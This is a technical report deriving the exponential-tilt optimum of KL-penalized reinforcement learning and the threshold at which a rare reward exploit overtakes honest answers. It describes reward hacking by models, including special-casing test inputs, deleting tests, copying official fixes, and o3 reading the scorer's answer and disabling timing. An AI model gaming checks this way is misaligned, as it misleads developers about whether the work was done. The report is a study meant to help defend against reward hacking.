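# When a KL penalty stops a reward exploit: the exponential-tilt optimum and its threshold

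## Rewards, reference models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers use it late in a language model's training, when the model already writes fluent text, to make its answers more helpful or its programs more often correct. But scoring rules have flaws, and training also raises the probability of outputs that score well only because of those flaws. One common safeguard subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The best possible outcome of training under this penalty has a known formula, which gives a partly exact answer to how well the penalty protects against a rare way of cheating.

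### Policies, proxies and exploits

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) computes the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called a policy and written π(y|x). A policy is in effect a very long list of possible responses, each with a probability, and training changes the probabilities. A response that exploits the reward may therefore be on the list before training starts, with a very small probability.

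The reward r(x, y) is the score of a response, given by either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a neural network trained to imitate human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a network to predict the log odds that a person would prefer one summary to the other, and used the network's output as the reward. Such scores are continuous and have no natural zero, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs to make the human-written summaries average 0. A verifier is a program that checks the response and returns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so the average reward is the fraction of responses that pass (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*).

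Either way, the reward is an imperfect proxy for what the developers want. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up for software tasks. The model receives a code repository as it stood at some past date and a description of a bug, and the reward comes from running hidden tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Passing the tests is a proxy for fixing the bug. An exploit is a response, or a class of responses, that gets a high reward without doing what the developers intended. For example, if the task is to write a function that sorts lists and the tests use five particular lists, a program that recognises those lists and returns stored answers passes every test but cannot sort any others. *Coding or Cheating?* lists this special-casing of test inputs as a known exploit, along with deleting the tests and exiting early with a success status.

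Reward exploits happen in real training runs and evaluations. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, during early training experiments, models retrieved the official fix from the repository's version history or copied a finished implementation out of a build directory. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its code searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the synchronisation on which the timing depended.

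With learned rewards, it is harder to say what counts as an exploit. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer that copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Their labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would make copying an exploit of the labelers. But copied sentences are also usually true, and nobody had told the labelers to penalize copying. A program with five stored answers is clearly an exploit, so the coding case is better for calculation.

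### The penalized objective

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref, it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

with the sum running over all responses y. In words: draw responses from π, take for each the logarithm of how much more probable it is under π than under π_ref, and average. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. With two outcomes one can do the sum by hand. If the reference model gives A 90% and B 10%, and the policy gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80, which comes to 0.51 nats. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and no pair has less.

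The penalized objective is then

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The reference model is the model before reinforcement learning, typically one that has already had supervised training on example answers, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an earlier checkpoint of the same run can serve instead. The coefficient β is an exchange rate: the amount of reward given up per nat of departure. Papers disagree about the letter. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, from a course on this stage of training, writes λ and remarks that in practice people often write β.

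The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses, then fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. On other tasks they adjusted β during training, because runs with the same β but different random seeds had sometimes ended at quite different divergences. A controller raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when below, by at most 2% per step. The targets were 10 nats for text with positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. This method sets a KL budget instead of a fixed penalty per nat.

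During training, Ziegler and colleagues subtract β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward of each sampled response, and the average of these deductions is the KL term. This lowers the reward of responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and raises the reward of less likely ones. They wrote that the term keeps the policy varied and keeps responses in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, since labelers judged only style. Their samples from a run without the penalty are strings of repeated words and exclamation marks.

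In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. By the end of training, the model was producing fluent text of the most offensive kind the labelers' instructions described. The penalty kept the language natural but did not prevent harmful content, because it measures departure from the reference model rather than harm.

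### Why this direction, and why tokens add up

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the two-outcome example, swapping the two distributions changes it from 0.51 to 0.37 nats. Machine-learning papers call KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over the policy's own responses, the reverse direction, and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward one. One reason to use reverse KL is convenience. As Lambert explains, the algorithm already samples responses from the policy, so it only has to score them under both models and subtract.

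For exploits, the more important reason is that the two directions of the KL divergence penalize different things. Suppose the reference model gives an exploit a probability of one in a million, and training raises that probability.

| Exploit share under the policy | Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 10% | 1.06 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 50% | 6.2 nats | 0.69 nats |
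| 99% | 13.6 nats | 4.6 nats |

The forward KL figures would be almost the same if the reference probability were one in a billion, because forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, which hardly ever include the exploit. It reflects only the drop in the probability of honest answers. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so it counts the exploit as often as the policy produces it, and each time the contribution depends on how improbable the exploit was under the reference model. At one in a billion, reverse KL in the 50% row would be 9.7 nats. If the reference probability were exactly zero, reverse KL would be infinite for any policy that ever produced the exploit, and the penalty would rule the exploit out entirely. Language models almost never give a token probability zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the probability of a whole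 sequence can still be astronomically small.

That smallness follows from the multiplication of token probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

ln π(y|x) = ln π(first token) + ln π(second token) + …,

each term conditional on the text before it. The penalty splits the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual implementation, in which every token carries its own share of the KL penalty while the reward normally comes once, at the end. Twenty successive tokens at which the reference model gives the required choice a probability of one half are together about as improbable as one in a million, and so are two tokens at one in a thousand each. The total is the same whether an exploit depends on a single odd decision or on a long run of mildly unusual ones.

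Long honest programs also have low probability. A 200-token program whose tokens average a probability of one half has a log-probability of about −139, whether or not it cheats. We should therefore compare the total probability of all programs that cheat with that of all programs that don't, rather than compare single responses. If training changes the shares of these two classes but leaves the proportions inside each class as they were, the divergence over all responses equals the two-outcome figure in the table. Any other policy with the same exploit share has a larger divergence.

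### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than language models and began in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as robots and chemical plants. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, studied systems that are subject to random noise and take effort to steer. He showed that, for a certain class of them, one can calculate the best control by simulating the system without any control and weighting each random path by its success, with the noise level acting as the temperature. His control cost was quadratic, and he did not call it a KL divergence. He also found a critical noise level below which the best control changes from steering between two targets to aiming at one. Todorov (2007), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, used the KL divergence explicitly. His controller can freely rescale the probabilities of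 a random process, and its expected control cost is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits later work by Theodorou and Todorov with connecting the two problems.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought KL control to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on existing melodies, then tuned a copy with rewards for obeying rules of music theory while penalizing its divergence from the original. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts the KL divergence, so it is the objective above with c in place of β. Their reason for caution, that designers often cannot fully trust a reward they wrote by hand, still applies. Ziegler and colleagues followed Jaques in applying the penalty to a 774-million-parameter version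 of GPT-2, and Stiennon and colleagues used it on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, remarks that work on language models largely rediscovered the mathematics of the optimum independently. The penalty itself can be traced to Todorov, whom Jaques and colleagues cite. It is no longer universal, and Lambert lists several recent recipes that leave it out.

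### A one-in-a-million exploit

Suppose a coding task is too hard for the model to solve. Out of a million responses from the reference model, one special-cases the tests and passes, and the rest are honest attempts that fail. The verifier gives the exploit 1 and every honest answer 0, so the exploit's reward advantage, Δr, is 1. With a reward model scaled as in Ziegler et al., the same advantage would be one standard deviation of the scores of the starting model's responses. The log-improbability of the exploit, L, is the natural log of the reference model's odds of giving an honest answer rather than the exploit, which is ln(999,999), or about 13.8 nats.

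Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled responses. In that many samples, the unchanged reference model would produce a one-in-a-million exploit about twice. A policy that always produces the exploit earns a reward of 1 and has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which exceeds the reward. At β = 0.05, a value that Lambert cites from a current training codebase, the penalty is only 0.69, so the reward exceeds it.

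A policy can also use the exploit only some of the time. At β = 0.1, using it 1% of the time raises the expected reward by 0.01 and the penalty by about 0.008, a small net gain, even though using it every time would be a net loss. So the penalty does not keep the exploit's probability at one in a million, even where it stops the exploit from becoming the policy's main behavior. What probability does the best policy give the exploit, and how far can β fall or the reward advantage grow before that probability stops being small?

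## The exact optimum and the condition for an exploit to overtake honest answers

At β = 0.1, the best policy produces the one-in-a-million exploit in about 2.2% of its responses. At β = 0.05, it produces the exploit in 99.8% of them. Both figures follow from a formula that holds for any reference model and almost any reward. To get the best policy, multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divide by a constant so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

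π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β)/Z is called an exponential tilt. Physicists know the result as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature.

### Deriving the tilt

The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the formulas below leave out x. Let q be any candidate policy. We want the q that maximizes

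J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[ q(y) / π_ref(y) ]

while its probabilities sum to 1. Lagrange's method deals with the constraint by adding ν(Σ q(y) − 1) to the objective, where ν is an unknown number, and setting the slope with respect to each q(y) to zero. This gives one equation per response:

r(y) − β( ln[ q(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + ν = 0.

Rearranging the equation gives ln q(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides produces the exponential tilt, and c must equal −ln Z for the probabilities to sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation.

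The solution is a maximum because the reward term is linear in q and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so the objective has a single peak. The peak cannot give zero probability to any response that the reference model can produce. As q(y) approaches zero for such a response, the slope of the objective with respect to q(y) grows without limit, so moving a little probability to that response raises the objective. The best policy therefore gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, including the exploit, however large β is.

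At the optimum, the reward that remains after the KL deduction is β ln Z for every response, so shifting probability between responses can't improve the objective. In the coding example at β = 0.05, β ln Z is 0.31. The exploit has a reward of 1 and a deduction of 0.69. The honest answers have a reward of 0, but they receive a bonus of 0.31 because the policy produces them much less often than the reference model does. Relative to the reference model, the optimum raises the probability of a response if its reward exceeds β ln Z and lowers it if its reward is below β ln Z.

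A second derivation needs no calculus. Take the logarithm of the tilt and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β[ln π*(y) − ln π_ref(y) + ln Z]. Put this into J(q). The terms in ln π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(q) = β[ ln Z − KL(q‖π*) ].

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So no policy can score more than β ln Z, and π* is the only one that scores that much. Dymetman proves the result this way in his paper on binary rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) use the same equivalence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* to treat training under the penalty as approximating a target distribution, which they interpret as a Bayesian update of the reference model.

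The identity requires Z to be finite. Z is finite whenever the reward is bounded above, as a verifier's reward is, but it can diverge for heavy-tailed rewards. The heavy-tailed case is relevant to the view that the threshold gives little protection.

Papers differ on whether β multiplies the penalty or the reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, puts the coefficient 1/β on the KL divergence, so its tilt is π_ref · exp(βr) and its maximum is (1/β) ln Z. A β of 20 in that paper corresponds to 0.05 here. In this report's convention, the tilt depends only on r/β, so doubling every reward gives the same optimal policy as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the optimal policy.

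### What a shortfall costs

It follows from the identity that a policy q falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(q‖π*). This lets us calculate how much a policy loses by cheating too much or too little. In the coding example:

| Policy | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the exploit | 0.0022 | 0.31 |
| Always uses the exploit | 0.38 | 0.0001 |

At β = 0.1, the exact optimum cheats 2.2% of the time, but a policy that never cheats does almost as well on the KL-penalized objective, falling short by about 0.2% of the reward for passing the tests. At β = 0.05, the policy that never cheats falls short by nearly a third of that reward, and the policy that always cheats is almost optimal.

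A neural network may be unable to represent π* exactly. The identity still holds for every q, so the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(q‖π*), which need not be the one that looks most like π*. In Dymetman's example, three of five possible responses are valid. One policy keeps the three valid responses in exactly the reference model's proportions but puts 7% of its probability on invalid ones. Another puts 88% on a single valid response and only 2% on invalid ones. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher. A policy can therefore score close to the optimum while distributing its probability very differently.

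### One token at a time

A language model never chooses a whole response at once, so the tilt must also have a form that applies to single tokens. Take a prefix, meaning the text generated so far, and define its soft value V as

V(prefix) = β ln E[exp(r/β)],

where the average runs over the reference model's completions of that prefix. For a complete response, V is simply the reward. For the empty prefix, it is β ln Z. The optimum then chooses each token with probability

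π*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · exp( [V(prefix + token) − V(prefix)] / β ).

To see why, add up π* over all responses that begin with a given prefix. The total is the reference probability of the prefix, times the average of exp(r/β) over its completions, divided by Z. Dividing the total for the longer prefix by the total for the shorter one cancels Z and leaves the formula above. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the proof, along with a recursion that computes the soft values backwards from the end of the response:

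V(prefix) = β ln Σ π_ref(token | prefix) · exp( V(prefix + token) / β ).

Each step of the recursion solves a one-token version of the original problem. The policy chooses the next token, the reward is the soft value of the prefix with that token added, and the penalty is the KL divergence for that token alone.

Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit consists of two unusual tokens in a row, each with a reference probability of one in a thousand, and set β = 0.1. The soft value is 0.002 at the start, 0.31 after the first unusual token, and 1 after the second. The first token earns no reward by itself, but the optimum raises its probability from 0.1% to 2.3% because the second can follow it and complete the exploit. The optimum then raises the second token's probability from 0.1% to 95.7%. Multiplying the two raised probabilities gives 2.2%, the same as the calculation for whole responses.

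The penalty therefore restrains the exploit almost entirely at the first token. Once the policy has produced that token, the rest of the exploit is a one-in-a-thousand continuation, which is too likely for a penalty of this size to stop. The same would be true if the prompt already contained the first token.

Soft values are hard to compute because an exact value requires an average over an enormous number of completions. Small errors in them can also accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, where the goal is to avoid c. They inflate the correct values by a small fraction ε wherever the latest letter is a. A sampler that uses these values token by token ends up at a distance from the optimum that grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until the distance is of order one. So although the token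 formula is exact, a network that learns the soft values approximately can end up far from the optimum over a long response.

### The threshold

For the comparison between cheating and honesty, suppose first that every exploit has the same reward and every honest answer has the same, lower reward. Divide the exploit's probability at the optimum by the probability of honest answers. Z appears in both and cancels:

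π*(exploit) / π*(honest) = [ π_ref(exploit) / π_ref(honest) ] · exp(Δr/β).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference:

ln( odds of the exploit at the optimum ) = Δr/β − L.

The exploit and honest answers are equally likely when Δr/β = L. The exploit is more likely than honest answers when Δr/β > L, or equivalently when β is below the critical value Δr/L.

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) derives the ratio for pairs of images from diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in steps. Nobody can compute Z, a sum over every possible image, but it cancels in the ratio. The paper uses this result to explain reward hacking. If two images are equally likely under the reference model and the worse one has the higher reward, the optimum produces the worse one more often, by a factor of exp(Δr/β).

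By the identity, a policy that always cheats and one that never does have equal scores exactly when the optimum gives the two classes equal probability, which happens at the critical β. There, the reward for always cheating just offsets the penalty on its 13.8 nats of divergence. Always cheating was a net loss at β = 0.1 and a net gain at β = 0.05 because the critical value for this exploit lies between them, at 0.072.

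The critical β falls slowly as the exploit gets rarer. For an advantage of 1:

| Reference probability of the exploit | L (nats) | Critical β | Exploit share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (1e-3) | 6.9 | 0.145 | 99.9998% |
| 1 in a million (1e-6) | 13.8 | 0.072 | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion (1e-12) | 27.6 | 0.036 | 0.05% |

The exploit is a billion times rarer in the last row than in the first, but the critical β is only four times smaller. This is because L grows logarithmically with rarity, by 2.3 nats for each factor of ten. The critical β is proportional to the reward advantage, so if the exploit's advantage were 2 instead of 1, every critical β in the table would double.

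An exploit with a reward advantage of 1 stays below half of the optimal policy's output only if its probability under the reference model is less than about exp(−1/β). That limit is about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1, one in 485 million at β = 0.05, and one in 300 trillion at β = 0.03, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same condition in *SAGE*, but from the opposite concern. They ask whether training under the penalty can make success common on long reasoning problems that the reference model almost never solves. Their theorem limits how far the optimum can move from the reference model. If responses with a positive reward have a total reference probability of p, and the largest reward is R_max, then the probabilities that the two assign to any set of responses differ by at most (exp(R_max/β) − 1) · p. For the coding example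 at β = 0.1, this bound is 0.0220, and the exact difference is 0.0216. At β = 0.05, the bound is 485, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The bound is small when R_max/β is well below ln(1/p), which is the same threshold rule. But p in the theorem is the probability of correct solutions. Under the penalty, how likely a response becomes depends only on its initial probability and its reward, so a β large enough to keep a one-in-a-million exploit rare also keeps a one-in-a-million proof rare if the two earn the same reward.

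If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor in the ratio formula is 1, and their odds stay the same as under the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, prove that this holds at every β, which matters when an exploit earns the same reward as honest answers that pass. The formula applies to each prompt separately, because each prompt has its own reward advantage and its own L. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. Under the exact tilt, the proportion of wrong answers among accepted ones did not change on any single problem, but it rose by 5.7 percentage points when pooled over all the problems. The tilt had raised the number of accepted answers by a different factor on each problem, which gave some problems more weight in the pool. A change in the overall rate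 of cheating may therefore come from a shift in the mixture of prompts.

### When honest answers differ in reward

A verifier gives every failed attempt a 0, so assuming a single honest reward is reasonable for a coding task that the model cannot solve. A reward model gives each answer its own score, and in that case it is wrong to define Δr as the exploit's reward minus the mean reward of honest answers.

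Suppose 99 in 100 honest answers score 0, one in 100 scores 2, and a one-in-a-million exploit scores 3. The mean honest reward is 0.02, so the adjusted rule puts the critical β at 2.98/13.8, or 0.216. But as β falls, the optimum shifts probability to the honest answers that score 2, and the exploit must overtake those. They are 10,000 times as common as the exploit under the reference policy, and the exploit scores only 1 more. It therefore overtakes them at β = 1/ln(10,000) ≈ 0.109, about half the value calculated from the mean.

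For the exact comparison, add up the tilted probabilities of all the responses in a class C:

π*(C) = π_ref(C) · E[exp(r/β)] / Z,

where the average runs over the reference model's responses within the class. Now define the effective reward of the class as

R_C = β ln E[exp(r/β)].

The class then behaves exactly like a single response with reward R_C, and the log odds become

ln[ π*(exploit) / π*(honest) ] = ( R_exploit − R_honest ) / β − L.

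This is the earlier rule with effective rewards in place of single rewards. The effective reward has the same formula as the soft value, because all the completions of a prefix also form a class. In the example, the effective reward of honest answers is 1.08 at β = 0.2 and 1.5 at the critical β of 0.109, compared with a mean of 0.02.

The same formula appears in Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, for a different purpose. They consider a single response whose true reward is uncertain, and the average runs over the possible values of that reward. Their expansion carries over to classes:

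R_C = μ + σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) + …,

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, and κ₃ the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. When β is large, only the mean matters. As β falls, the spread of rewards counts for more, and in the limit of very small β the effective reward is the highest reward in the class. It is never below the mean, so treating honest answers as if they all had the mean reward always underrates them.

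The correction applies to exploits too. If rewards for exploits and honest answers are normally distributed with equal variance, the σ²/(2β) terms cancel and the rule based on means is exact. The rule is inaccurate when rewards vary more in one class than in the other, as when a special-cased program that always earns the same reward competes with honest programs of very uneven quality.

### Normally distributed honest rewards

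Suppose that honest rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the scale that Ziegler and colleagues used, and that the exploit always earns a fixed reward s. For a normal distribution, the expansion stops after the variance term, so the effective reward of honest answers is exactly 1/(2β). The log odds of the exploit are

s/β − 1/(2β²) − L.

Lowering β increases both of the terms that contain it, but the second, which favours honest answers, grows faster than the first, which favours the exploit. The log odds peak at β = 1/s, where they equal s²/2 − L. The exploit can therefore dominate at some β only if s exceeds √(2L), which is 5.26 for a one-in-a-million exploit.

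| Exploit reward s | Critical β from the mean | Range of β in which the exploit dominates | Largest exploit share at any β | Honest answers scoring at least s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | none | 0.009% | 1 in 740 |
| 5 | 0.36 | none | 21% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.32 to 0.11 | 98.5% | 1 in a billion |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.07 | over 99.99% | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion |

An exploit with a reward of 3 never comes close to overtaking honest answers. Among a million responses from the reference model, about 1,350 honest answers score 3 or more, compared with one exploit. The tilt multiplies the probability of each of those honest answers by at least as large a factor as the exploit's, whatever the value of β. It also shifts a normal distribution of honest rewards to a mean of 1/β without changing its width. At β = 1/3, honest answers at the optimum already average 3, so the exploit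 has no reward advantage to offset its rarity.

An exploit with a reward of 6 takes over, because honest answers that score this high are about a thousand times rarer than the exploit. It takes over at β = 0.32, a lower value than the mean honest reward suggests. At that point the effective reward of honest answers is 1.55, so the exploit's advantage is 4.45 rather than 6, and dividing this by β gives the required 13.8.

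As a rough rule, an exploit dominates whenever it is more common than honest answers that score as well, but the row for a reward of 5 is an exception. That exploit is about three and a half times as common as honest answers scoring 5 or more, yet its share never exceeds 21%. Its share is largest at β = 0.2, where honest answers that score 4 or 4.5 still carry a lot of weight because there are many more of them.

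### Why the exploit can lose its lead again

According to the table, an exploit with a reward of 6 falls behind honest answers again when β drops below about 0.11, so a weaker penalty would restore honest behavior. The calculation is correct, but it depends on honest answers with extremely high rewards. At β = 0.11, the optimum's honest answers have an average reward of about 9. Under the normal distribution, fewer than one honest answer in a billion billion scores that high.

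The second crossing therefore exists only if the reward of honest answers has no ceiling, or has one above the exploit's reward. If no honest answer can score more than M, where M is below s, the effective reward of honest answers never exceeds M, however small β becomes. The log odds of the exploit are then at least (s − M)/β − L. This bound grows without limit as β falls, and the exploit dominates at every β below (s − M)/L.

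If the normal distribution is cut off at 4, the exploit with a reward of 6 overtakes honest answers at β = 0.33 instead of 0.32. The change is small because the cut removes few of the honest answers that matter at that point. The effect is much larger at β = 0.1. With the full normal distribution, the exploit share has fallen back to 2.2%. With the cut, honest answers have an effective reward of 2.9 instead of 5, and the odds favour the exploit by more than ten million to one.

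Hahami and colleagues found a related failure in the formula for normal distributions. They applied the pessimistic version of the effective reward, which has the opposite signs and weights low rewards most heavily, to ten reward models that disagreed about one response. At small β, the formula for normal distributions gave a value below the lowest of the ten scores, which is impossible for a weighted average of them. The exact expression approached the lowest score but never fell below it. In our case, the formula gives a value that is too high, since 1/(2β) exceeds the highest possible honest reward once β is below 1/(2M). With a ceiling of M = 4, this happens at β = 0.125, just before the supposed second crossing.

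In practice, rewards are bounded. A verifier's reward is at most 1, and a reward model can give only finitely many scores to responses of limited length. At very small β, the class containing the highest-scoring response has the most probability. If some honest answers score higher than the exploit, honest answers regain the lead once β is small enough. If the exploit scores higher than every honest answer, reducing β after the exploit has overtaken them only increases its lead.

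## How sharp the threshold is

At the critical β, the optimum gives the exploit and honest answers equal probability. On either side of that point, the balance shifts along a curve whose shape is the same for every exploit. Converting the log odds from the threshold rule into a probability gives

exploit share = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = Δr/β − L.

The share is the logistic function of x, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Here x is the distance past the threshold in nats. The reward advantage, the penalty and the exploit's rarity affect the share only through x. If honest answers differ in reward, the curve still holds when Δr is computed from effective rewards.

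| x (nats past the threshold) | Exploit share |
|---|---|
| −6.9 | 0.1% |
| −4.6 | 1% |
| −2.2 | 10% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
| 4.6 | 99% |

Li and colleagues write the same curve in terms of a verifier's pass rate. If the reference model passes with probability a, the optimum passes with probability s·a/(1 − a + s·a), where s = exp(1/β). Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating the β that produces it, because a pass rate is easier to interpret than β. For an exploit, the same calculation gives β = Δr / (L + ln[share/(1 − share)]).

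The exploit's share goes from 10% to 90% when its reward advantage divided by β grows by 2 ln 9, or 4.39 nats, regardless of the exploit's rarity or reward. In the running example, where a one-in-a-million exploit has a reward advantage of 1, this happens as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062, a cut of 27%. If β is fixed, the reward advantage has to grow by 4.39β, which at β = 0.05 takes it from 0.58 to 0.80.

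With β and the reward advantage fixed, the reference probability has to rise 81-fold to take the exploit's share from 10% to 90%. At β = 0.05 and an advantage of 1, the optimum gives a 10% share to an exploit with a reference probability of one in 4.4 billion, and a 90% share to one with a probability of one in 54 million. The switch therefore happens over a narrow range of β but a wide range of reference probabilities. Still, nobody is likely to know the reference probability of an undiscovered exploit to within a factor of ten, and at the threshold an error of that size can change the predicted share from 50% to 91%.

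When Δr/β is far below L, each further drop of one nat cuts the exploit's share by a factor of about e. At twice the critical β, Δr/β is half of L, so the odds of the exploit are the square root of its odds under the reference model. A one-in-a-million exploit then appears about once in a thousand responses. To keep its share below 1%, β must be at least 0.108, which is 1.5 times the critical value.

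### Rarity and length

The switch is always 4.39 nats wide, but the threshold, Δr/β = L, grows as exploits get rarer. As a fraction of the threshold value of 1/β, the width is therefore 4.39/L. The table shows this relative width for a reward advantage of 1.

| Reference probability | β at 10% share | Critical β | β at 90% share | Relative width in 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.145 | 0.110 | 64% |
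| 1 in a million | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 32% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0393 | 0.0362 | 0.0335 | 16% |
| 1e-100 | 0.00438 | 0.00434 | 0.00430 | 2% |

For a one-in-a-million exploit exactly at its threshold, cutting β by 1% raises the share from 50% to 53%. For an exploit with probability 1e-100, the same cut raises it from 50% to 91%.

Probabilities like 1e-100 are realistic for exploits that require many unusual choices. If each choice has a reference probability of one in a thousand, ten choices give an L of about 69 nats and a relative width of 6%, and 33 choices give a relative width of 2%. The width depends on the number of choices that separate the exploit from honest answers, not on the length of the text.

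Adding unusual choices while keeping the total reward the same also lowers the critical β. With 33 such choices, the critical β is 0.0044, about a seventh of 0.03, the lowest fixed value that Ziegler and colleagues used. At β = 0.03, the optimum would almost never produce this exploit, so the abruptness of the switch would not matter in practice.

The switch can sharpen at an ordinary β only if the reward grows as the exploit becomes less probable. Suppose an agent can cheat at ten steps that are independent under the reference model, each cheat has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward is 10 if the agent cheats at all ten steps and 0 otherwise. The critical β is 0.072, as for a single cheat with a reward of 1, but the relative width is 3.2% instead of 32%. The ten steps switch together because the reward is all-or-nothing. If each cheat earned its own reward of 1, the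 tilt would act on each step separately, and the share of cheating at each step would follow the ordinary curve with its 32% width.

### The parallel with a phase transition

The exponential tilt can be read as a Boltzmann distribution with β as the temperature and negative reward as the energy. In the running example, the exploit is a single state of low energy, and the honest answers are 999,999 states of higher energy. At high temperature the honest answers are together more probable because there are so many of them, but as the temperature falls, the exploit becomes more probable because its energy is lower. Ice melts for a similar reason. It has lower energy than liquid water, but the molecules in liquid water have far more possible arrangements.

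A first-order phase transition, such as melting, is a jump in the first derivative of the free energy (*Proof of Rounding by Quenched Disorder of First Order Transitions*, 2011). The free energy here is −β ln Z. The derivative of ln Z with respect to 1/β is the mean reward, which equals the exploit share in the running example, so a first-order transition there would mean a jump in the exploit share.

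The exploit's share does not jump at any finite L. In the running example, ln Z is very nearly ln(1 + exp(Δr/β − L)), which is a smooth function. As L grows with u = Δr/(βL) held fixed, (ln Z)/L approaches 0 for u below 1 and u − 1 for u above 1. This limit has a corner at u = 1, where the share jumps from 0 to 1. At finite L, the curve passes ln 2/L above the corner, which is 0.05 for a one-in-a-million exploit.

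Physicists call this rounding a finite-size effect. *Finite size scaling of the balls in boxes model* explains that near a first-order transition, the distribution of energies typically has two peaks, one for each phase, and the range in which both peaks exist shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the system. The exploit problem also has two peaks, at the exploit's reward and the honest one. *Phase probabilities in first-order transitions using machine learning* (2024) cites a result by Imry that the rounding is inversely proportional to the product of the squared side length of the system and the latent heat, which is the energy absorbed in the transition. For a two-dimensional lattice, the squared side length is the number of sites, so the product is the latent heat of the whole lattice. Its counterpart here is the reward advantage, Δr, and the width of the switch in 1/β is 4.39/Δr.

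Melting a gram of ice raises the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements by nearly 10²³, so melting looks perfectly abrupt. The corresponding number for the exploit is only 13.8, so the switch to it takes a 27% cut in β.

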